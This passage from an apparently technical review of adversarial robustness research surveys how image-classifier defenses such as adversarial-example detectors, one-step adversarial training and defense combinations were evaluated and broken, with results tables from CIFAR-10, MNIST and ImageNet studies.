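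In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defense with its public code and added improvements to the attack one at a time. The figures are percent accuracy on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
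| The same, made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while making the adversarial examples improved the attack on CIFAR-10 more than any other single change, because CrossMax had been masking the gradients. The examples were then tested on the real defense. Combining these attacks with a second team's reduced robust accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. A network can therefore have interpretable gradients and still have very little robustness.

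The first version of this evaluation, however, wrongly reported accuracy near zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes the bug he found. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied its budget of 8/255 to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so changes could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and for the corrected version they saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate program.

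Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the defense and a correctly limited attack. He called this result preliminary, and it is compatible with the 13.6% for the public version. He also questioned whether all the remaining errors should count as failures. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, they mostly agreed with the network's new labels, seeing a road where there had been a house and a mountain where there had been sea. Zhang and colleagues also found some interpretable changes among their own adversarial examples, but others didn't look like anything recognizable.

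## Why do detectors of adversarial examples fail?

Most detectors recognized the attacks their designers had tried, but attackers who knew about a detector could make adversarial examples that it missed. More generally, Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that anyone with a reliable detector could use it to build a classifier that is just as reliable against changes half as large. Such classifiers are hard to build, so reliable detectors should be too.

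A detector lets the system reject an input instead of classifying it. The defense succeeds if it either classifies an attacked image correctly or rejects it. This looks easier than classification, because detecting that something is wrong with a picture of a frog doesn't require recognizing the frog. By 2017, attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and several groups had found statistics that differed between ordinary and attacked images.

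A detector that rejects every image catches every attack, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of clean images that the detector rejects.

### Ten detectors from seven papers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They first used a strong attack on the classifier alone, as if the attacker did not know about the detector. If a detector withstood that, they attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their attack searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a chosen wrong label, so they measured robustness by the average l2 length of the change. That average was 2.05 for an undefended MNIST network.

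| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| *A second network* | | |
| An extra "adversarial" class | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always fooled, by changes 10% larger |
| A separate network that sees the image | Catches 98% on MNIST | Always fooled, by changes 13% larger |
| A separate network that sees inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Fooled by changes 34% larger |
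| *Principal components* | | |
| Weight on the last components | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Fooled by changes to the first components |
| Classification from the first components only | Not tested | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Components of inner layers | Rejects over 90% of clean images | Not needed |
| *Statistical tests* | | |
| Comparison of two sets of images | Finds no difference | Not needed |
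| Density of similar training images | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Fooled on MNIST by changes 86% larger |
| *Randomness or blurring* | | |
| Disagreement under random dropout | Catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Fooled 98% of the time, by larger changes |
| Blurring before classification | Corrects 80% of weak attacks | Fooled by changes no larger than usual |

Several of these detectors had seemed effective only because their designers tested them against weak attacks. The network that examines inner layers caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM, but it caught a smaller share from a stronger attack, even when the attacker didn't try to evade it.

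Other detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. Principal component analysis describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered from most to least variable across the dataset. On MNIST, adversarial examples had unusual weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always black in real MNIST images but slightly brighter in adversarial ones. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared on that dataset.

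The density test estimates how closely an image's features resemble those of training images with the same label. It failed on CIFAR-10 because, in 80% of cases, the adversarial example scored as more typical of its new label than the original image did of its own.

### Attacking the classifier and detector together

To fool both parts of a defense at once, Carlini and Wagner added a term for the detector to the attack's objective:

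$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\big(\ell(x')+\ell_D(x')\big)$$

The first term keeps the attacked image $x'$ close to the original $x$. The second, $\ell$, falls as the classifier's score for the target class rises relative to its scores for the other classes. The third, $\ell_D$, is positive when the detector flags the image and zero otherwise. The constant $c$ sets the weight on fooling the defense relative to keeping the change small. For the density test, the attack first found an image that fooled the classifier, then started the joint search from that image.

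For a detector that is itself a network, they combined the two networks into one with an extra class. Let $Z_i$ be the classifier's score for class $i$, and let $D$ be the detector's score, which is positive if it considers the image adversarial. The combined network keeps the original scores and gives the extra class a score of

$$(D(x)+1)\cdot\max_i Z_i(x).$$

If the highest class score is 10 and $D$ is 0.5, the extra class has the top score, 15, so the system rejects the image. If $D$ is −0.5, the extra class scores only 5 and the system keeps the classifier's answer. An ordinary attack that targets one of the original classes in this combined network must therefore evade the detector too.

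Whether an attack gets past a detector can depend heavily on the objective it optimizes. The dropout detector runs a network many times while randomly switching off some of its units, and rejects images on which the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the combined-network trick, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Its measure of disagreement was computed from probabilities, which can vary by orders of magnitude, so no single value of $c$ worked throughout the search. They then dropped that measure and looked for an image that many randomly thinned networks would all misclassify in the same way, which fooled the defense 98% of the time.

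It was also the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner considered "not completely broken". On CIFAR-10, it made the changes an attack needed about five times larger, with an average l2 length of 1.1. But they still judged these changes imperceptible. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 color values, a change of that length is about 5 levels out of 255 each.

Keeping a detector's weights secret may not help much either. An attacker trained a copy of the extra-class detector on different images, and attacks on the copy fooled the original 98% of the time. The changes to the attacked images were only 4% larger than those needed to transfer attacks between undefended networks.

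### Later detectors

One of the ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined was a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality. It compares the distances from an image to its $k$ nearest neighbors, $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$, measured in the network's inner layers:

$$\mathrm{LID}=\frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1)+\log(r_k/r_2)+\dots+\log(r_k/r_k)}$$

An image with neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 4 scores 1.4, while one with neighbors at 3.5, 3.8 and 4 scores 16.2 because its neighbors are all about equally far away. The detector's designers found that adversarial examples had high scores, and their own joint attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explain that following the gradient changes which images are the nearest neighbors, which makes the gradient unreliable for the attack.

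They evaded the detector without using that gradient or any knowledge of the detector, by making adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. At a budget of 0.015, accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the attacked images, compared with 98% of clean ones. The designers told them that they had meant the measure for studying adversarial examples, not as a defense.

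Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke a CIFAR-10 detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the class scores change. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way. PGD makes the network far too confident in the wrong answer, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop beside the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the answer.

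Tramèr and colleagues avoided both signs by copying the scores of a real image. To make the network classify a frog as a ship, they altered the frog image until its ten scores nearly matched those of an ordinary photograph of a ship. The detector caught 17% of these examples. When the attack also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some clean images.

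A related detector added a second test to catch examples unusually far from the decision boundary. The test rejects an image if changing the network's answer takes too many attack steps. The attackers made a confident adversarial example, then moved it back toward the original image until it passed both tests. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacks. The attackers also evaded a detector attached to a generative classifier by matching a real image's features at an inner layer.

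Asymmetrical adversarial training, a more serious attempt, trains one detector per class on adversarial examples from the other classes, so that the ship detector learns to reject frogs altered to look like ships. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive. Its designers had tested it with a sensible adaptive attack, but they tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors when they needed to fool only the one for the class the classifier predicted. Attacking one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%. In a second version, which uses the detectors as the classifier, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. More attack steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about another point, so these networks do have some robustness, though less than networks trained with ordinary PGD training.

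The weighted sum in a joint attack can make a detector look stronger than it is. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out that such an attack may use most of its allowed perturbation to make an image look harmless to the detector, while the classifier still gets the image right. Their attack first changes the image to fool the classifier, then to evade the detector, and switches back if the classifier starts getting the image right again. It also removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. For example, if brightening two pixels equally would best fool the classifier, but the detector responds only to the first pixel, the attack brightens only the second.

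Bryniarski and colleagues used this attack on four detectors that nobody had broken before. The classifiers these detectors protected all fell to 0% accuracy, and the detectors did worse than random guessing at telling attacked images from clean ones. One detector relies on "honeypots", weaknesses deliberately planted in the network to lure attacks into producing a recognizable pattern. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues raised this to 100% with the same budget, at a false positive rate of 5%.

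Researchers now routinely attack their own detectors. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks that target the classifier and detector jointly, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) attacks each detector through its own anomaly score. The detector proposed in *Learning to Verify* did better under adaptive attack without the "signature" that the method is named after. *USAD* (2026) maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic, with no weight to balance them. This is much the same test as in 2017, and it could waste the attacker's budget in the way Bryniarski and colleagues describe.

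### How to turn a detector into a classifier

In the proof, Tramèr calls a detector robust on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it meets two conditions. It must label the clean image correctly, without rejecting it. For every change of size up to $\varepsilon$, it must either give the correct label or reject the changed image.

Given such a detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything:

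1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of the input for one that the detector accepts.
3. Output the label of the accepted image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on a picture of a frog at a budget of 8, and an attacker changes each pixel value by at most 4. The search in step 2 changes each value by at most 4 more, so every image it considers is within 8 of the clean picture. Within that distance, the detector labels every image it accepts "frog". The search always finds an accepted image, because the clean picture is within 4 of the attacked one and the detector accepts it. The new classifier therefore outputs "frog" for any such attack.

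The same argument applies to every image on which the detector is robust, so the new classifier's robust accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$ is at least as high as the detector's at $\varepsilon$. The argument works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality (going from one image to another through a third is never shorter than going directly).

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits but correct only one.

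The construction also works in reverse. Rejecting any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of an image that the classifier labels differently turns a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. Detection is therefore easier than classification, but only by a factor of two in the size of the change.

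### What fourteen detectors implied

The theorem lets readers check a detector's claimed robustness before anyone has attacked it. If a paper reports 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255, the theorem implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

Many papers report only error rates, so Tramèr used a cautious bound:

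$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-(\text{clean error}+\text{missed attacks}+\text{false positives})$$

At an l2 budget of 4, one CIFAR-10 detector had 5% clean error, missed up to 19% of attacks and rejected up to 20% of clean images. Subtracting these three rates from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy exists at a budget of 2. The best known classifier had 10% robust accuracy at that budget.

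Tramèr checked fourteen published detectors, and twelve of them implied a classifier better than any then known. The table gives percentages for some of the detectors and for the best classifiers at half the perturbation budget.

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | l2, 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| Anomaly detection | CIFAR-10 | l2, 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
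| Asymmetrical adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | l2, 1.7 | 90 | 66 |
| Generative classifier with detector | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 26/255 | 80 | 44 |
| Noise and attack steps | ImageNet | l-infinity, 26/255 | 7 | 5 |
| Noise alone | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 66 | 79 |

None of the papers had mentioned such an advance in classification. Tramèr thinks the most likely explanation is that most of them tested only fixed attacks. The comparison is therefore a little harsh on designers who never claimed their detectors would stop an adaptive attacker, as with local intrinsic dimensionality.

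The check can show that a claim is suspicious, but passing it is little evidence that the claim is true. The detector that uses noise alone passed comfortably, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The l-infinity claims for asymmetrical adversarial training, 30% and 55% at 8/255, would have passed too.

As classifiers improve, detectors also need higher robust accuracy to imply an advance. By 2026 the best CIFAR-10 classifier had about 74% robust accuracy at 8/255, so a claim of 74% robust accuracy with rejection at 16/255 would no longer imply one.

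### The theorem's limits

The theorem leaves open whether good detectors are possible, because it ignores computing time. Step 2 may have to search an enormous number of images. If each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 pixel values can change by up to 4 in either direction, the picture can have up to $9^{3072}$ neighbors, a number with 2,932 digits. A fast, reliable detector would therefore imply only a classifier too slow to run, and such a classifier might be much easier to build than a practical one.

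Tramèr doubts that computation is the main obstacle to robustness, because adversarially trained networks can already fit their training images, so they seem to be limited more by data. The construction needs no extra training data, and it uses unlimited computation only when classifying, not during training. Other researchers have proved that, for one artificial problem, robustness requires more data however much computation is available. But computation is the obstacle in some other artificial problems, and the theorem can't rule out a practical detector for those.

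Defenses with proofs offer some support for the factor of two, though the evidence is only two pairs of figures. One CIFAR-10 classifier has a provable robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a separately developed detector has 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier has 33% and the detector has 32%. The detector runs efficiently, so the match isn't just a consequence of the theorem.

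The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, where the attacker can change a small area of the image as much as they like, because the usual measure of a patch's size, its number of adjacent pixels, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Evidence about patch detectors therefore has to come from attacks, and it is mixed. *SpaNN* (2025) reports that attacks designed to evade its patch detector became less effective at fooling the underlying model. The same attacks evaded other patch detectors, and cut the detection rates of two of them well below what their designers had reported for adaptive attacks.

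Rejection may still be useful as an addition to adversarial training. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, adversarially train a classifier and let it reject inputs on which its predictions are inconsistent. They object that researchers usually assign no penalty to rejecting an attacked image, even when the change is so slight that the classifier could have classified it correctly. When they penalized rejection more heavily for smaller changes, their method reduced the total loss under strong adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

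## When does adversarial training itself fail?

Adversarial training fails when the attack used in training stops finding input changes that cause errors. The network can lower its training loss by making that attack ineffective while remaining vulnerable to stronger attacks. This happened to early networks trained on one-step attacks, and it explains many of the problems with later variants and with defenses that combined adversarial training with another component.

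### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on a one-step attack much like FGSM, except that it moved an image toward the class to which the network gave the lowest probability instead of away from the correct class. They tested the network with the same attack and with an iterative version that repeats it in small steps. The table gives accuracy in percent. Without an attack, both networks in the table classified about 78% of images correctly.

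| Budget (out of 255) | One step, ordinary network | One step, trained network | Many steps, ordinary network | Many steps, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8 | 73.5 | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 27.2 | 74.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 27.2 | 74.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 29.5 | 73.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The network did almost as well against the attack it had trained on as on clean images, but training improved its accuracy against the iterative version by less than one point at the largest budget. The one-step columns also contain a warning sign. The attack does no more damage at a budget of 16 than at 4, so it isn't searching the budget well. Kurakin and colleagues reported all this themselves. They also tried training on iterative attacks, but saw no benefit and suggested that much larger networks might be needed.

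They also found that a network trained on FGSM examples could classify attacked images better than clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a simple, predictable change to the image. If every attacked image of a frog carries a similar faint pattern, the network can learn to recognize the pattern instead of the frog. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label or took several steps, so they advised against measuring robustness with FGSM.

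*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even with attacks that never use the correct label, so hiding the label from the attack may not prevent it. The paper suggests that after one-step training, a small step along the gradient can lower the loss, which makes the attacked image easier to classify than the original.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

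Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why one-step training goes wrong. Write $a_\theta(x)$ for the image that the training attack produces against weights $\theta$. The worst-case loss is then

$$\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=L(\theta,a_\theta(x),y)+g_\theta(x),$$

where the gap $g_\theta(x)$ is the amount by which the attack falls short of the worst case. Training minimizes only the first term on the right. It can do this by making the network robust, which lowers the left side too, or by making the attack worse, which widens the gap and leaves the worst case as bad as before.

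Suppose brightening a pixel by 1 level raises the loss slightly, brightening it by 8 lowers the loss, and darkening it by 5 raises the loss a lot. FGSM follows the slope at the original image, brightens the pixel by 8, and produces an easy training example. A network whose loss bends like this in many places near its training images has a low training loss and almost no robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary network, but 7% on the adversarially trained one, where its direction also had almost nothing in common with the iterative attack's. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so the loss around the images hadn't become flat. But the gradients had become a poor indicator of which direction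 would raise the loss most, so the training itself had produced gradient masking.

An attacker could get around the masking without knowing the weights. With perturbations of up to 16/256, the trained network misclassified 26.6% of one-step adversarial examples made using its own gradients and 36.3% of those made on a different, undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues had expected their network to resist attacks transferred from other networks. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient also helped the attacker, because it moved the starting point away from the original image, around which the loss curves sharply.

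As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained can't weaken these examples because it has no influence over them. One network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 defense competition in which the attackers had no access to its weights. Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness only against such attackers, so Athalye and colleagues left the method out of their study of white-box defenses.

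Adversarial examples made on a fixed network don't reflect new weaknesses in the network being trained. Cascade adversarial training combines iterative examples made on an earlier network with one-step examples made on the current one. Its robust accuracy is far below that of PGD training, which suggests that neither source of examples approximated the worst case well.

### Catastrophic overfitting

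In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) got one-step training to work, which had seemed impossible, by starting the step from a random point within the perturbation budget. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Where the training attack starts | Step size (out of 255) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
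| The original image | 8 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The original image, with training stopped early | 8 | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| The change made to the previous batch | 8 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| A random point | 8 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| A random point | 10 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| A random point | 16 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

Seven-step PGD training with the same speedups reached 50.69% accuracy under attack, but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for one-step training. For a small MNIST network, Wong and colleagues could compute the exact accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.1, and one-step training did as well as PGD training (96.8% against 96.7%). Training against a weak attack can therefore produce real robustness.

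The rows with 0.00% show what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well for many epochs (passes through the training data), and then robustness to PGD disappears almost at once. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, plotted accuracy under both attacks during FGSM training, and the two curves stayed close until about epoch 23. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 100 batches to see the collapse in more detail.

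| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *Andriushchenko and Flammarion, around epoch 23* | | |
| Accuracy under FGSM (%) | 43.5 | 86.7 |
| Accuracy under PGD (%) | 40.1 | 0.0 |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| *Pan, over 100 batches* | | |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 73 | 80 |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD (%) | 44 | 11 |
| Similarity of one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Measured only against the training attack, the network would seem to have suddenly improved. Short iterative attacks are also misleading. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network.

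Gradient alignment measures how well the slope at an image predicts the slope nearby. It is the average cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point $\eta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\right]$$

If the gradient is the same everywhere in the budget, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst change exactly, as it did for the linear classifier. When the alignment is 0.05, the gradients are nearly at right angles to each other, and a single long step doesn't help find the worst change.

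Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. FGSM from the original image always changes a pixel by the full budget, so a network might learn to resist only changes of exactly that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD and then pushing every pixel change out to the full budget. Training on those examples gave 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety apparently doesn't explain why the random start helped.

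They proposed that the random start works by making the changes smaller. With steps of 10, a pixel that starts at −6 ends at 4, and only pixels that start at −2 or above reach the limit of 8. On average, the total change is about as long as if every pixel had moved by 7, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. To test this, they removed the random start and cut FGSM's step from 8 to 7. With early stopping, that gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

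This also explains why the random start stops working. Networks trained with a random start fell to 0% again at a budget of 10/255. Two-step PGD training and free adversarial training also collapsed, though at larger budgets, so taking more than one step raises the budget at which training fails but does not prevent the failure.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one filter in a network with only four had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Its weights had grown much larger than the other filters'. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find a single responsible filter in deeper networks.

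Pan measured how little the training loss changes between robust and collapsed weights. He started from a running average of past weights, which stayed robust throughout training, and moved in a straight line to the weights of the collapsed network. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, while the network lost about 70% or more of its robustness to PGD. In the equation above, the gap grew while the first term hardly changed.

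Catastrophic overfitting is a different problem from robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, robustness declines gradually, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

### Variants that claimed to beat PGD training

Researchers have tried to improve PGD training by changing nearly every part of it. Some of these changes made networks harder to attack without making them much more robust. The table shows three well-known cases, with figures in percent.

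| Variant | Dataset | Budget | Earlier figure | Under a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet | 16/255 | 27.9 | 0.6 |
| Feature scattering | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 60.6 | 36.64 |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55 | 44 |

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used 53 machines to bring PGD training to ImageNet, and added a loss penalty that grows with the squared difference between the network's class scores (logits) for a clean image and for its attacked version. Its claimed 27.9% accuracy under attack was far above earlier ImageNet results. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced that to 0.6% in the same threat model, mainly by running PGD for many more steps. The loss around each image had become bumpy, which slowed the attack but didn't stop it. They also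 noted that the method trained on attacks toward a particular wrong class, which is a narrower search than the min-max objective requires.

The penalty itself probably doesn't cause the failure. TRADES uses a similar penalty and lost only some of its measured robustness when re-evaluated, perhaps because its inner search maximizes the same difference that training then penalizes. Pan's own training method, much like logit pairing, penalizes the squared difference between scores on clean and attacked inputs, and its best runs keep about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack.

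Feature scattering trains on an attack that moves the internal features of a batch of images, as a group, away from those of the clean batch, instead of raising the loss on each image. The attack uses no labels, so it avoids label leaking. But moving features a long way doesn't necessarily push an image toward a wrong answer, which is a real attacker's only goal. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the network, its accuracy fell 24 points, to below the 44.04% of the original PGD-trained network.

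Geometry-aware reweighting keeps PGD as its training attack but gives more weight to images on which PGD fools the network in fewer steps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj and colleagues (2021) multiplied the network's class scores by a constant before computing the attack's gradient, and accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 44%. This scaling doesn't change the network's predictions, so the extra 11 points came from a weakness in the original attack. They attribute that weakness to the reweighting, which rescales the loss for some images. PGD used a similar loss during training, so the same distortion may have weakened the training attack too, but this case is a less clear example of the pattern than the other two.

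Friendly adversarial training shows that a milder training attack need not cause such losses. Its attack still fools the network before stopping. Avoiding the losses seems to depend on whether the attack keeps finding inputs the network misclassifies as the weights change.

### Adding another defense to adversarial training

Adversarial training can fail when it is combined with a second defense. In their 2020 study of thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. They attribute this to training on a weak attack. If the second defense hides the gradients from the attack used during training, that attack produces weak adversarial examples, and the network trained on them ends up less robust than it would have been with plain PGD training.

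Thermometer encoding shows how large this effect can be. Its designers couldn't run ordinary PGD on strings of ones and zeros, so they invented an attack for the encoded inputs and trained the model on examples made with seven steps of it. Without adversarial training, a model using the encoding kept 50% accuracy under that attack but 0% under Athalye and colleagues' attack, so the designers' attack had missed at least half of the images that could be successfully attacked.

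When combined with adversarial training, the encoding kept only 30% accuracy under attack, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. Adding the encoding therefore reduced robustness by roughly 20 points, whereas the claimed 80% would have been a 30-point improvement.

Athalye and colleagues found that putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier neither reduced nor increased its robustness.

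Tramèr and colleagues also list asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses one detector per class, among these combinations. Even its better version reached only 37%, about seven points below the original PGD-trained network. The other two defenses on their list, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net, would make it hard for a standard training attack to find the worst change, the first because of its jumps and the second because it deletes pixels at random.

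A component added after training can't weaken the attack used during training, and it seems to do less harm. For example, the neural differential equation defense on RobustBench scored 2.4 points below the adversarially trained network it started from.

Designers could avoid much of this by finding the strongest attack they can on the combined defense before training, then training against that attack. This takes a lot of computation when the defense is random or slow, because the extra gradients have to be computed for every batch. Designers should also report results for adversarial training alone on the same network, since a combination can look good next to an undefended network even when the second component has reduced robustness.

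### Fast training in 2026

One-step training takes relatively little compute, so researchers have kept looking for ways to prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented collapse even at a perturbation budget of 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. *SORA* (2026) groups many later remedies by strategy, such as adding random noise or adapting the attack's step size.

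Pan and Yao (*FastAT Benchmark*, 2026) trained the same small network with more than twenty methods, three times each, without extra data. They kept the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images, which is why plain FGSM training doesn't score zero. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, in percent.

| Method | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
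|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 42.49 | 37.28 | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 48.27 | 43.09 | 32 |
| SSAT | 51.46 | 38.33 | 35 |
| ELLE (penalizes a curved loss) | 47.19 | 32.46 | 49 |
| GradAlign | 52.87 | 47.99 | 94 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 55.97 | 49.99 | 43 |
| NuAT (penalizes differences in outputs) | 54.63 | 50.10 | 49 |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 54.17 | 50.49 | 117 |

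The best one-step methods come within half a point of PGD training and take less than half the time. LIET's success also suggests that label leaking mattered beyond early experiments.

But PGD accuracy is a bad guide for choosing among these methods. SSAT has higher accuracy than FGSM with a random start under 50 steps of PGD, but it drops 13 points under AutoAttack and falls well behind. ELLE's average accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 points, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. NuAT does well here, but on CIFAR-100 it reaches only 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for PGD training with averaged weights. A one-step method that works on one dataset may therefore need retuning for another.

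Pan tried to rescue training after a collapse begins. His method checks PGD accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and, if it drops by more than 8 points, replaces the weights with their running average. His base method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, but none of four runs collapsed once he added this check, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%.

Three of those four runs never triggered a reset, so they provide little evidence about whether resets work. A more useful test compared two thresholds on a run that was identical up to the collapse. The 8-point threshold triggered a reset in time, and the network finished at 50.61%. A 10-point threshold triggered one an epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and the network finished at 7.94%. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

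The reset works only if the average it returns to is robust. In plain FGSM training it isn't, because the average deteriorates along with the weights. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network produce a particular output. On that view, the training attack supplies the pattern, much as in label leaking.

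Testing on held-out images doesn't always reveal a collapse either. In one of Pan's runs without the reset, the network's accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD stayed at 59%, higher than any of his healthy networks scored on the test set. Its accuracy on the test images under AutoAttack was less than 8%.

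## Which features of a defense explain its survival?

PGD training probably survived because it trains a network against nearly the worst change an attacker can make. This also makes the loss smoother around each image, so later attacks have caused few additional errors. Its modest claims, public code and ordinary architecture made its reported accuracy easier to believe, but they didn't make its networks more robust.

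Five features could explain its record:

1. Training minimizes the same worst-case loss that an evaluation measures.
2. The deployed model is an ordinary differentiable network, so standard attacks are already adaptive.
3. The designers claimed little.
4. The designers attacked their own network hard and released it.
5. Training smooths the loss around each input, so gradients stay informative.

PGD training has all five features, at least roughly, so its history can't show which ones mattered. The evidence has to come from defenses that have only some of them.

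If a paper claims a robust accuracy of $C$ and the true worst-case accuracy is $R$, attacks can lower the claimed figure by at most $C-R$. Designers can shrink this difference, and so help the claim hold up, by raising $R$, which makes the network more robust, or by lowering $C$, which corrects the claim but leaves the network unchanged.

### Modest claims

Cascade adversarial training is the clearest case of a claim that held because it was modest. Its claimed accuracy under attack was 16%, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. PGD training keeps over 70% at the same perturbation budget, so a defense's claim can hold even when the network is not much use.

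A modest claim isn't enough to explain a defense's survival, though. PixelDefend claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, almost exactly what Mądry and colleagues claimed for PGD training (45.8%). The PGD training claim held, but PixelDefend's accuracy fell to 9%.

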